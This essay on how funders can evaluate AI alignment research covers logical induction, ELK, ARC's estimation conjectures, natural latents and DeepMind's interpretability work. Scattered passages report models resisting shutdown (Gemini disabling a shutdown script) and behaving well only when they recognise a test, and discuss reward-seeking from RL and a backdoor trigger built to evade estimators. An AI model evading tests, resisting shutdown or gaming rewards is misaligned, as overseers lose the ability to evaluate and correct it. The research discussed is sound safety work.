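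The comparison with perpetual motion machines shows how a general theory could justify confidence about a system nobody has built. But physicists can dismiss those machines quickly because conservation of energy has survived an enormous number of tests. Expected utility theory has a long history in economics, but no comparable record of predicting how AI systems will turn out. Ngo also pointed out that AI systems had solved several "grand challenges", such as chess, with much less general intelligence than people had expected them to need. Yudkowsky conceded during the debate that the abilities of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were some evidence for a view close to Christiano's.

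The order in which a theory and its evidence appear should matter only because people can adjust a flexible theory until it fits whatever they already know. A prediction made in advance guards against this. Relativity made one about how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and astronomers' measurements in 1919 supported it. But a funder should not insist on a successful advance prediction, as the history of Darwin's theory shows. In 1859, most of the support for his theory came from facts that naturalists already knew. Darwin predicted in 1862 that a moth with an extraordinarily long tongue must feed on a certain orchid from Madagascar, but nobody described the moth until 1903.

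### Guideposts and links between strands

MIRI looked for signs of progress in the research itself. It wrote in 2018 that its new programme seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than its earlier work had, meaning that researchers could tell from the work what to do next. It was also encouraged by useful connections between strands of research that had looked unrelated. An assessor can ask whether a programme's last few problems came out of its own earlier work, and whether two lines of work have ever turned out to be connected without anyone planning it.

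In the 1930s, Alonzo Church, Gödel and Turing gave very different definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can compute. All the definitions picked out the same functions, which suggested that the three had found something real. A criterion that counts such agreement as a good sign would therefore have supported Turing's work when Ngo's criterion might have counted against it.

Judging a theory by whether it produces fruitful problems would have favored the vortex theory of the atom, which was wrong. In 1867, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted rings of swirling ether. Peter Guthrie Tait began classifying knots in the hope of explaining the chemical elements, and the theory gave mathematicians good problems for about twenty years. Knot theory is still an active branch of mathematics. Fruitful problems show that a subject has structure worth studying, but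 not that atoms, or the AI systems people will build, have that structure.

### Use in existing systems

One sign of a promising theory is that people can use it on a system that exists today. Dewey's most concrete objection to HRAD rested on this criterion. Sadi Carnot's theory would rightly have met it, because he worked out the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine in 1824 by thinking about the steam engines of his time. His limit also applies to engines that nobody had yet imagined.

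Number theory would have failed the test in 1940, when the mathematician G. H. Hardy was pleased that nobody had found a warlike use for it. Less than forty years later, it became the basis of a widely used method of encryption. Still, today's AI systems are much closer to advanced AI than those of 2017 were, so they are a better guide to it, and failing the test now counts for more against a theory.

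### What logical induction proves

Logical induction, the result that Open Philanthropy could review only in confidence in 2016, is a good case to score. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 as its probability for φ, and must buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements.

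A trader is a rule that looks at each day's prices and decides how many shares to buy or sell. Let T_i(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for a sale. Let W be a possible assignment of true and false to all statements, so that W(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. If W is correct, the trader's total gain after n days is:

the sum, over all days i up to n and all statements φ, of T_i(φ) × (W(φ) − P_i(φ))

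Nobody knows which assignment is correct, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate this gain for every assignment still consistent with the list of proven statements. A trader exploits the market if, as the days pass, its possible gains have no upper limit but its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to compute the trading rule for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

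The main theorem is that a computer can generate prices that meet this criterion with any theorem prover. The algorithm simulates a growing collection of traders with limited budgets, combines their orders, and searches for prices at which the combined order cannot gain more than a tiny amount under any assignment. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly with prices.

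The criterion produces sensible beliefs. For example, if nobody can ever disprove φ, its price cannot approach zero. Suppose it did. A trader could buy one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, eventually owning as many shares as it likes without spending more than $1 in total. Since φ might still be true, each share might be worth $1. The trader's possible gain would therefore have no limit, which counts as exploiting the market, and the criterion forbids that.

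Garrabrant and colleagues use similar traders to prove many other results:

- If there is no efficient way to predict the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give about a 10% probability to each possible digit.
- If a program can efficiently list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to trust them before the theorem prover reaches them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician Hardy coming to trust the unproven claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan after checking enough of them.
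- A statement can say of itself that the reasoner will give it a probability below 50% on day n. The reasoner's probabilities for such statements approach 50%, so they cause no paradox.
- The reasoner does not expect its later beliefs to be wrong in any particular direction, and in a precise but limited sense it trusts them.

### Scoring logical induction

The logical induction result does best on the criterion of unexpected links. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner should have. They designed logical inductors to have only two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit in practice, and proved that the other ten follow. They did not invent most of these properties to suit their answer, since other researchers had asked for them decades earlier. But they chose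 which properties to list. They are unsure whether a logical inductor makes good use of old evidence, or reasons well about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, and the result would look less impressive if the list included those properties.

By Laudan's test, logical induction was rapid progress, since it resolved the conflict between two of MIRI's earlier methods and solved several older problems at once. Later progress was slower. Logical inductors do not make decisions, even about what to think about next, and a related theory for decision-making came seven years later, in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer.

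Lakatos would have approved of the new theorems that came from the logical induction criterion, but he cared mainly about facts about the world, and logical induction doesn't predict how any particular AI system will behave. It therefore also fails Ngo's demand for advance predictions. It does pass the test of offering a compelling insight. People can see at once why a reasoner reasons badly if its beliefs let others make unlimited money, and why it would be remarkable if avoiding this were almost enough to reason well. But the insight is about mathematical uncertainty and doesn't show how to make an AI pursue the right aims.

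The "no alternatives" argument gives logical induction little support, because Garrabrant and colleagues describe several other approaches and say there is no consensus on the right one. Their argument from similar theories is better. They compare logical induction to Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones. No computer can run it, but many practical methods share its idea of combining the predictions of many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. A sceptic could reply that AIXI is just as similar to logical induction and has been much less useful.

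The work showed the signs of progress that MIRI itself looks for. It joined Solomonoff's approach to Haim Gaifman's method for assigning probabilities to logical statements, both published in 1964, and it left a list of open questions and a reason to pursue them. MIRI also saw in it "at least a clue" to why people say "probably" when they reason about mathematics.

Logical induction's weak point is its use in real systems. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and call their running time "abysmal". Most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, and no general procedure can work out how long that will be, so a user could never tell whether today's probabilities were good yet. The closest practical work may be *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), in which Daniel Paleka and colleagues measure how much money a trader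 could make from contradictions in an AI system's forecasts. If a system gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can bet against both and be sure of a profit. But this idea goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, so the paper is weak evidence that logical induction itself is useful.

How much weight a funder should give this score still depends on whether they accept MIRI's premise that alignment requires understanding such reasoning. If they reject it, the score is mainly evidence that the team is good at mathematics.

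### A theory of today's training

A theory published in December 2026 has almost the opposite profile. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits become more common in a model during reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good outputs. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind these changes. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. They hope it will help people compare and test the verbal arguments that have dominated the subject, and find ways to remove the pressures that make harmful traits spread.

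The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to work out what will earn a reward. For example, suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. A trick that suits one task raises its score there by 20 points, while guessing what the grader wants raises its score by 1 point on every task. The trick adds 0.2 points to the average score and the guessing adds 1 point, so training rewards the guessing more. With only two kinds of task, the trick would add 10 points to the average and the guessing would still add 1, so training would reward the trick more.

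*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a simple mathematical model. Even if an AI rarely thinks about reward at first, sufficiently varied training can make this way of thinking dominant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between cases where it becomes dominant and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. This is a definite claim that experimenters can check on real AI models. One reader pointed out that usefulness across many tasks cannot define reward-seeking, because arithmetic is useful across many tasks too. Experimenters therefore need a separate way to recognise reward-seeking before they can count it.

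Apollo Research and OpenAI had published one in July 2026. They trained copies of a model, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning, on invented documents about what its grader likes and what some other authority likes, such as its users or the law. They found that copies from later stages sided more with the grader. By 4 December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a project done during a training course, had tried the same method on Olmo 3 and not found the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers had released versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

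One failed replication on a different model does not refute the July finding, and neither study directly tests Trait Selection Decomposition. But after about five months, the theorists have a specific result to explain. They will meet Lakatos's standard if they can say which feature of Olmo's training prevented the effect and correctly predict what happens in a third model, but not if they patch the theory by saying only that Olmo is different.

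The new theory does less well on the other criteria so far. Biologists have long explained the spread of traits by selection, so its central insight is less surprising than logical induction's, and nobody has had time to find unexpected links. It also applies to the methods developers use now, which may change. A funder who relied only on quick tests would always prefer this kind of work to logical induction, whatever the long-term value of each.

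### The criteria compared

The times below are rough estimates based on these cases.

| Question for the assessor | What it detects | How researchers can game it | Time to a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do changes to the theory predict new facts? | A programme that only explains away its failures | Make vague predictions, or ones that rivals also make | Months to decades |
| How fast is it solving problems now? | A young theory that is overtaking an established one | Choose easy problems, or divide one problem into many | One to three years |
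| Has a serious search found no alternative? | A theory with few possible rivals | Search half-heartedly, or define the problem so that only one theory fits | Immediate, but weak until outsiders have searched for years |
| Did similar theories succeed? | A method with a good record | Choose flattering comparisons | Immediate, if there is a record |
| Does it explain things it was not designed to explain? | Structure that the researchers did not build in | Choose the list of successes afterwards | Unpredictable, often years |
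| Is there a plan for its known difficulties? | A theory that people may be abandoning too early | Write a detailed plan that avoids the hardest difficulty | Days |
| Can an outsider grasp why the main idea would matter? | Where the hard part of the problem lies | Offer a slogan | Hours |
| Did it make successful predictions in advance? | A theory that is more than a story fitted to known facts | Make many predictions and report the successes | Months to decades |
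| Does the work suggest its own next steps and link separate strands? | A subject with real structure | Keep producing problems that matter only within the programme | Months to a few years |
| Can people use it on existing systems? | Contact with the systems that people actually build | Demonstrate it on a toy example chosen to work | Weeks to months for theories of current systems, possibly decades for others |

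## Testing theory with counterexamples and proofs

Most of the signals in that table take months or years to arrive, but a theorist can sometimes get one in an afternoon by looking for a counterexample, a single case in which a proposal fails. Computer scientists often design algorithms this way, and Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, adapted the method to alignment in *My research methodology* (2021).

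### Looking for a story in which the method fails

Christiano calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method that avoids this however the facts about neural networks turn out, and that developers can use without falling behind their competitors. He works roughly as follows:

1. Propose a training method.
2. Look for a plausible story in which the method produces an egregiously misaligned AI or costs too much to compete. One story is enough to reject the method.
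3. If no story comes to mind, specify the method in more detail, which makes its flaws easier to find. If a precise method still has no failure story, build it and see how it works.
4. If there is a story, revise the method or replace it.
5. If every method fails and no new idea comes, add detail to the stories and check whether they contradict anything known about the world.
6. If the stories hold up, look for a general reason why alignment might be impossible, or for an extra assumption that would make it possible.

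Christiano tests the stories as well as the methods. In one story, an AI predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom, so it never needs concepts that people would recognise. Christiano realised this was impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But the same difficulty arose when he assumed only that the AI used concepts simpler and stranger than human ones, so he went back to looking for a better method.

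In 2021 he guessed he had a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story. He said this optimism came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions", so a funder still has to judge his research taste. Unlike in MIRI's early work, an outsider can join in at step 2 without sharing that taste.

### A round on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied the method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. They imagine an AI that predicts what cameras will show if people follow a given plan, and a planner that picks the plan with the best-looking predicted video. Some plans tamper with the cameras, and their videos may look better than those of any plan that leaves them alone. The predictor may contain the information that someone has tampered with the cameras, but the video does not show it.

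Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond in a vault. The obvious proposal is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" For training, people supply the right answers in cases they can check.

In the failure story, two very different reporters would fit the training data perfectly, because they give the same answers whenever people are right. One translates the predictor's knowledge, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, only the translating reporter will reveal the theft.

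A researcher might then revise the proposal by penalising complicated reporters, hoping that translation is simpler than imitating a person. But the predictor may use concepts so unlike human ones that translation is more complicated, and then the penalty favours the reporter that imitates a person. The researcher must find another revision or give up on this approach.

According to *Consider trying the ELK contest*, much of the ELK report looks for differences between the two calculations that a reward could exploit. ARC ran the contest in early 2022, mostly to find people it might hire. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes, but nobody solved the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) still count ELK among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike deception or flattery, which public benchmarks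 can measure.

The argument shows that correct answers on checkable cases do not guarantee an honest reporter, but not how often real training would produce a dishonest one.

### Whether worst-case tests are too strict

Many people object that the AIs in these stories are unrealistic. No real network will simulate physics atom by atom or reason from a neat list of axioms, so a method that fails on such a network might still work in practice.

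Christiano replies that real networks will be messy but will probably still do things that resemble logical deduction or physical modelling. He doubts that a method that fails on a simple version of such reasoning will work on a complicated one, and he knows of no alignment method that works because a network is complicated. A larger network is more likely to have some parts that people can understand, but also more likely to have some that they can't.

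This is a good reply if the goal is a guarantee. It is less convincing against a method that relies on a regularity experimenters have found in trained networks, because the imaginary network may lack that regularity. The Alignment Research Center concedes that its approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models", and accepts this so that it can consider many ideas quickly. Christiano thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter, so he wanted theory and experiments to proceed at the same time. A funder can use a failure story to decide which experiment to run, without treating it as proof that the method is useless.

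Researchers must also use their own judgment to decide whether a story is "plausible". Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decided that a story was good enough to justify abandoning a method, since people had raised an early version of one objection years before he changed course. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. Yet he had remained hopeful about the method, which uses AI assistants to help people judge plans, until at least mid-2017. A researcher can always hope that a small revision will deal with a counterexample, so the funder should ask when each objection appeared and when the researcher dropped each method.

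### ARC's mathematical targets

A mathematical conjecture leaves less room for this sort of judgement, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has increasingly tried to state its hopes as conjectures. *A computational no-coincidence principle* discusses a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that led to one of them. Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in π, although nobody has proved it. Gowers suggests that they believe this because an imbalance without a reason would be an outrageous coincidence, and they see no sign of a reason.

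ARC's version is about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can be undone. A circuit that works on 3n bits has 2²ⁿ possible inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambles them roughly at random, each output has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of also ending in n zeros, so about 2ⁿ of these inputs should produce such an output. With n = 10, that is about 1,000 of roughly a million inputs. It would be an outrageous coincidence if none of them did.

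The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is an efficient checker which takes a circuit and a fairly short piece of advice, and has two properties:

- For every circuit where the event never happens, some piece of advice makes the checker accept the circuit.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the checker accept.

The advice does not have to be a proof, because the checker may wrongly accept a few circuits. If the conjecture is true, every coincidence of this kind has a reason that someone could point out and a computer could check. ARC hopes the same is true of surprising facts about neural networks, such as a model never misbehaving in any test.

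ARC's Jacob Hilton has said that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the event failed to happen for too many random circuits, because its absence would then no longer be a coincidence. He thinks this very unlikely. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from outside ARC, proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions. Critics could therefore also challenge the conjecture by refuting a stronger version, which would show that either the weakened version or the assumption was false.

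### Estimating behaviour without sampling

In late 2025, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* set a more practical target. People usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. This could fail badly with an AI that behaves well whenever it might be under test. ARC wants to estimate the behaviour "mechanistically", from the network's weights. Its matching sampling principle is that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

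Michael Winer's June 2026 account of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) agenda illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with whole numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose someone wants to know what fraction have an even number of prime factors, checks 1,000 at random, and finds that 530 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect 50% and assumes that the numbers checked are no evidence about the others, so its estimate rises only to about 50.000003%. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate may be terrible, but ARC expects there to be an explanation of why it is wrong, which someone could add to the estimator as advice.

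The best result so far concerns networks with random weights, before any training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with the average and spread of the inputs. They calculate how each layer changes these, along with correlations and a few measures of how far the values depart from a bell curve, until they reach the output. For a network of width n and a small enough target error ε, the running times grow as follows:

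Sampling: n²/ε²

Their best method: n/ε²

The proof assumes random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with a more common activation function, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. It did even better on rare events. With about as much computation as N samples require, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. N samples would usually include no such event.

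Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. The next step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. Details that the present method ignores can become important during training. *Low probability estimation* provides some earlier evidence of the difficulty. In its tests on small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, the best methods still ran the network on samples, but concentrated on inputs likely to produce the rare event. They beat methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity, although both kinds beat simple sampling.

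### Results that count against the programme

In June 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on its method for random networks. ARC strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling altogether, but in the first prize round, which used networks with 32 hidden layers, variations on sampling tended to do best. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, attributes the problem to small errors that build up from layer to layer. One entrant found that the advantage of ARC's method shrank from 46 times at four layers to 1.3 times at 32.

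The organisers then made the networks four times wider and half as deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that they wanted to make methods like ARC's more competitive. One such method, which 504aldo describes in *Everything we tried*, reached about tenth place on the public leaderboard. The change was a sensible way to attract ideas ARC could use, but it made the contest a weaker test of ARC's expectation. The first round does not refute the matching sampling principle, since a better method may exist, but it shows that several months of public effort did not produce one for deep networks.

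ARC had also hoped that mechanistic methods could always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling shrinks like 1/N, so adding up the errors for every N gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there was always a mechanistic method with a finite total. On 4 December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. The team had found methods that achieve a finite total for several kinds of problem, and the counterexample does not refute ARC's original principle, which requires only that mechanistic methods do at least as well as sampling.

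This reflects well on how ARC works, because a programme whose conjectures are never refuted is probably not making risky ones. But the original principle is harder to refute, since ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". If someone proved that a class of methods could not match sampling, ARC could reply that the class was too narrow.

A funder could therefore give more weight to whether ARC finds good toy examples. Winer wrote that continued failure to find them "will be a huge red flag", and ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of how to describe the structure that training creates and use it to improve an estimate. Progress on real trained networks is also easy to measure. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, the largest such network that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A substantial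 effort to understand a network with 432 parameters had failed.

### The natural abstractions hypothesis

Eliciting latent knowledge would be much easier if AI systems used the same concepts as people. John Wentworth thinks they largely will. His natural abstractions hypothesis is that most details of a system don't affect things far away from it, and that many kinds of mind will learn to use a small summary of the information that does. For example, someone heating a room needs to know the temperature of the air, but not the position of every molecule.

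Wentworth supported this with theorems. One of them, the telephone theorem, is about information passing along a chain, as in the children's game where each player whispers a message to the next. In the limit of a very long chain, the only information about the start that survives is what each link passes on perfectly.

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner examined the programme in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023). They wrote out several of the proofs more rigorously, but their main concern was that the theorems did not establish the claims that mattered for alignment. The theorems describe information that is present in many parts of a system, but do not show that people or neural networks build their concepts from it. They also do not identify which of the countless possible summaries of that information are the concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted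 more precise definitions and more experiments.

Wentworth and David Lorell have since closed part of this gap with a theory of "natural latents". Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and someone tosses it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. The bias has two useful properties:

- Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about the afternoon's tosses by looking at the morning's.
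- Either batch is enough on its own to work out the bias quite accurately.

A concept with both properties is a natural latent. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the tosses but may think in different terms. Alice's concept has the first property, so once its value is fixed, the morning and afternoon tosses are independent. Bob's has the second, so he can work out its value from either batch. If Bob's concept could still vary once Alice's was fixed, the two batches would vary together and would not be independent. So Alice's concept must determine Bob's. If both concepts have both properties, each person can translate the other's.

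In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell prove that this still works approximately when the properties hold only approximately, as with the coin. This addresses the critique by giving conditions under which two minds can translate each other's concepts. But nobody has proved that "diamond", let alone "what the user wants", meets those conditions inside a trained network. The theorem also assumes that the two minds make the same predictions, and part of the worry about advanced AI is that it will predict things people cannot.

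Work on natural latents has also had quick feedback. In 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof of a related result about approximation. About two months later, Lorell reported that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had shown it to be wrong. Lorell also gave a new proof using a different measure of error.

### What a proof leaves open

Even a correct proof that a theorem follows from its definitions cannot show that those definitions capture the problem people wanted to solve. This formalisation gap affects logical induction as much as natural latents, and it also exists in fields with a much better record.

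Christiano's favourite precedent is cryptography. Early cryptographers worked with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret. These gradually led to precise definitions such as semantic security, which requires that an attacker can efficiently work out no more about a message's contents with the encrypted message than without it. In 1996, Paul Kocher showed that attackers could recover secret keys by timing how long a computer took to use them. The theorems were still correct, but the definitions had not accounted for timing.

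*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* is a clear example of this gap. Nayebi defines alignment as a group of people and AI systems reaching approximate agreement on a list of objectives, then proves that with enough objectives or enough members, no amount of computing power can avoid certain overheads. Nayebi describes this as a limit on "alignment itself". But an AI might serve a person safely if it knew only a few of their objectives and asked before doing anything that could affect the rest. Someone who thinks of alignment that way can accept the proof without accepting that it shows a limit on alignment itself.

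ARC has the same problem at a later step. Even with a perfect estimator, ARC would need a mathematical description of good behaviour to compare the AI with, and Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet formulated this as a well-defined conjecture.

### Checking the choice of theorem

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, which makes this gap more important. AI systems settled many open problems in mathematics in 2026, and the counterexample Hilton and colleagues reported shows that AI can also settle an alignment group's own conjectures.

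Proving ten new theorems in a year used to be evidence that a team was unusually skilled, but now it may show little more than access to a good AI model. Funders should therefore spend less time asking whether a team can prove its conjectures and more time asking why it chose them.

A funder can apply Christiano's method to the definitions by asking someone outside the team to describe an AI that meets the formal definition of safety but is obviously dangerous. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raised a problem of this kind. ARC recommends his posts on obstacles to the agenda. In his example, an AI could decide to misbehave only when it sees the factors of some enormous number that nobody can currently factorise. An accurate estimator would report that the probability of misbehaviour is practically zero under the inputs researchers are considering,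 even though the AI would misbehave if it ever saw the factors. The outsider should also look for the opposite mistake, an AI that seems perfectly safe but fails the definition.

When proofs take little effort, a funder can also test how much a theorem depends on its exact wording. An AI system can try to prove a dozen variants with slightly different assumptions or measures of error. If only one odd version is true, the funder should ask what justifies that version. Lorell's repaired proof passes part of this test if the new measure of error is as useful as the old one for everything the team wanted to build on the result.

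Before looking for a proof, the team should write down what it will do next if the conjecture is true and what it will do if it is false. If the two plans are the same, the funder has no reason to pay for the theorem as alignment research, though it may still be good mathematics. The plan for a true result should also name the smallest trained network on which the team will try to use it. For ARC, the 432-parameter network would be a good place to start.

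## Testing a long-term bet on today's models

ARC starts from mathematics and hopes to reach trained networks later. Other researchers start from today's models and look for a proxy task, which is a task they can measure now that stands in for a later goal nobody can measure yet. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's interpretability team had turned to proxy tasks over the previous year. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which is as long-term a bet as much of alignment theory. It was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and thought it had been measuring that progress badly.

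### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model behaves as it does, often by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A single activation usually responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across many activations.

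A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites a list of activations x as a weighted sum of learned patterns, which researchers call features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of a feature and each z is that feature's strength. Training pushes the SAE to make the sum close to x while keeping almost all the strengths at zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) rewrote lists of 2,304 activations from a small Google model using only 80 to 320 features at a time, out of 73,728. If the method works, a researcher can read a short list of the concepts in use, such as legal terminology or DNA sequences.

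Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged them by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of active features, and the scores improved. But nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a better score would let anyone do. Nanda, the team's leader, admits in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he learned little in the first half of that year.

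Korznikov and colleagues later showed how misleading such scores can be. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check which ones the SAEs found. In their more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

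They also compared ordinary SAEs on real models with partly random ones, including a version whose directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for how easily an AI system could explain their features, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of making precise edits to a model. An SAE can still learn something within 37 degrees, but a measure that gives both kinds nearly the same score is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found a model's real concepts.

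### A task with a right answer

The team learned more once it asked what SAEs were useful for. Team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to test them on spotting prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of a model's activations with a threshold. Probes can pick up accidental patterns in their training data. Smith and colleagues expected that a classifier using only a few SAE features would avoid this and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

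They trained both kinds of classifier on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. They scored each classifier on a scale where 1 means it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance.

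The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About twenty features together fit it but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs also lost relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar kinds of prompt would have missed nearly all of the loss.

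Even so, the team found one failure hard to interpret. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle, or the SAEs might have learned the concept badly. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. Through an SAE feature that responded to question marks, the team had discovered that only its harmless examples contained questions, and it removed clues like this before training the linear probes. Smith and colleagues cut back their SAE research because several other groups had also reported poor results and convincing successes were rare.

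Nanda still thinks SAEs are good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but they do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Others have not abandoned SAEs either. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them as a valuable tool.

### Subtracting the thought of a test

Google DeepMind's main example of a successful proxy task came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

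A small Anthropic team led by Jack Lindsey took the difference between Sonnet's activations on two prompts, one suggesting that it was being tested and the other that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted this difference from Sonnet's activations while it took the tests, a technique called steering. With steering, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. Researchers had worked on SAEs for years, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for uses like this, but SAEs did no better than the difference between two prompts. Google DeepMind says that a year earlier it would have predicted that SAEs would do better.

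The 8% figure is hard to interpret because the subtracted pattern might include something related to misbehaviour. Removing it could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened, but thinks researchers must check for it. Models also differ in how much their behaviour depends on recognising a test. Rajamanoharan and others on the DeepMind team later found that Gemini can take undesired actions even when it can tell it is being tested.

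### The procedure

Google DeepMind's researchers begin with a theory of change and use it to pick a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help but is out of reach for now. One example is stopping future models from acting differently in tests. The researchers then look for a proxy task, which they consider good if success at it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star.

The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and linear probes, and develops a new method only if these fail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they did not need to look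 inside the network. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same instruction, so the explanation did not cover every model.

Researchers who would rather follow their curiosity can do so for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. They should then find a task that tests what they think they have discovered, and describe the result without interpretability terms. "Steering with this pattern makes the model blackmail people more often" is better evidence than "this feature seems to represent awareness of tests". If they can't find a task, they can extend the period once before moving on.

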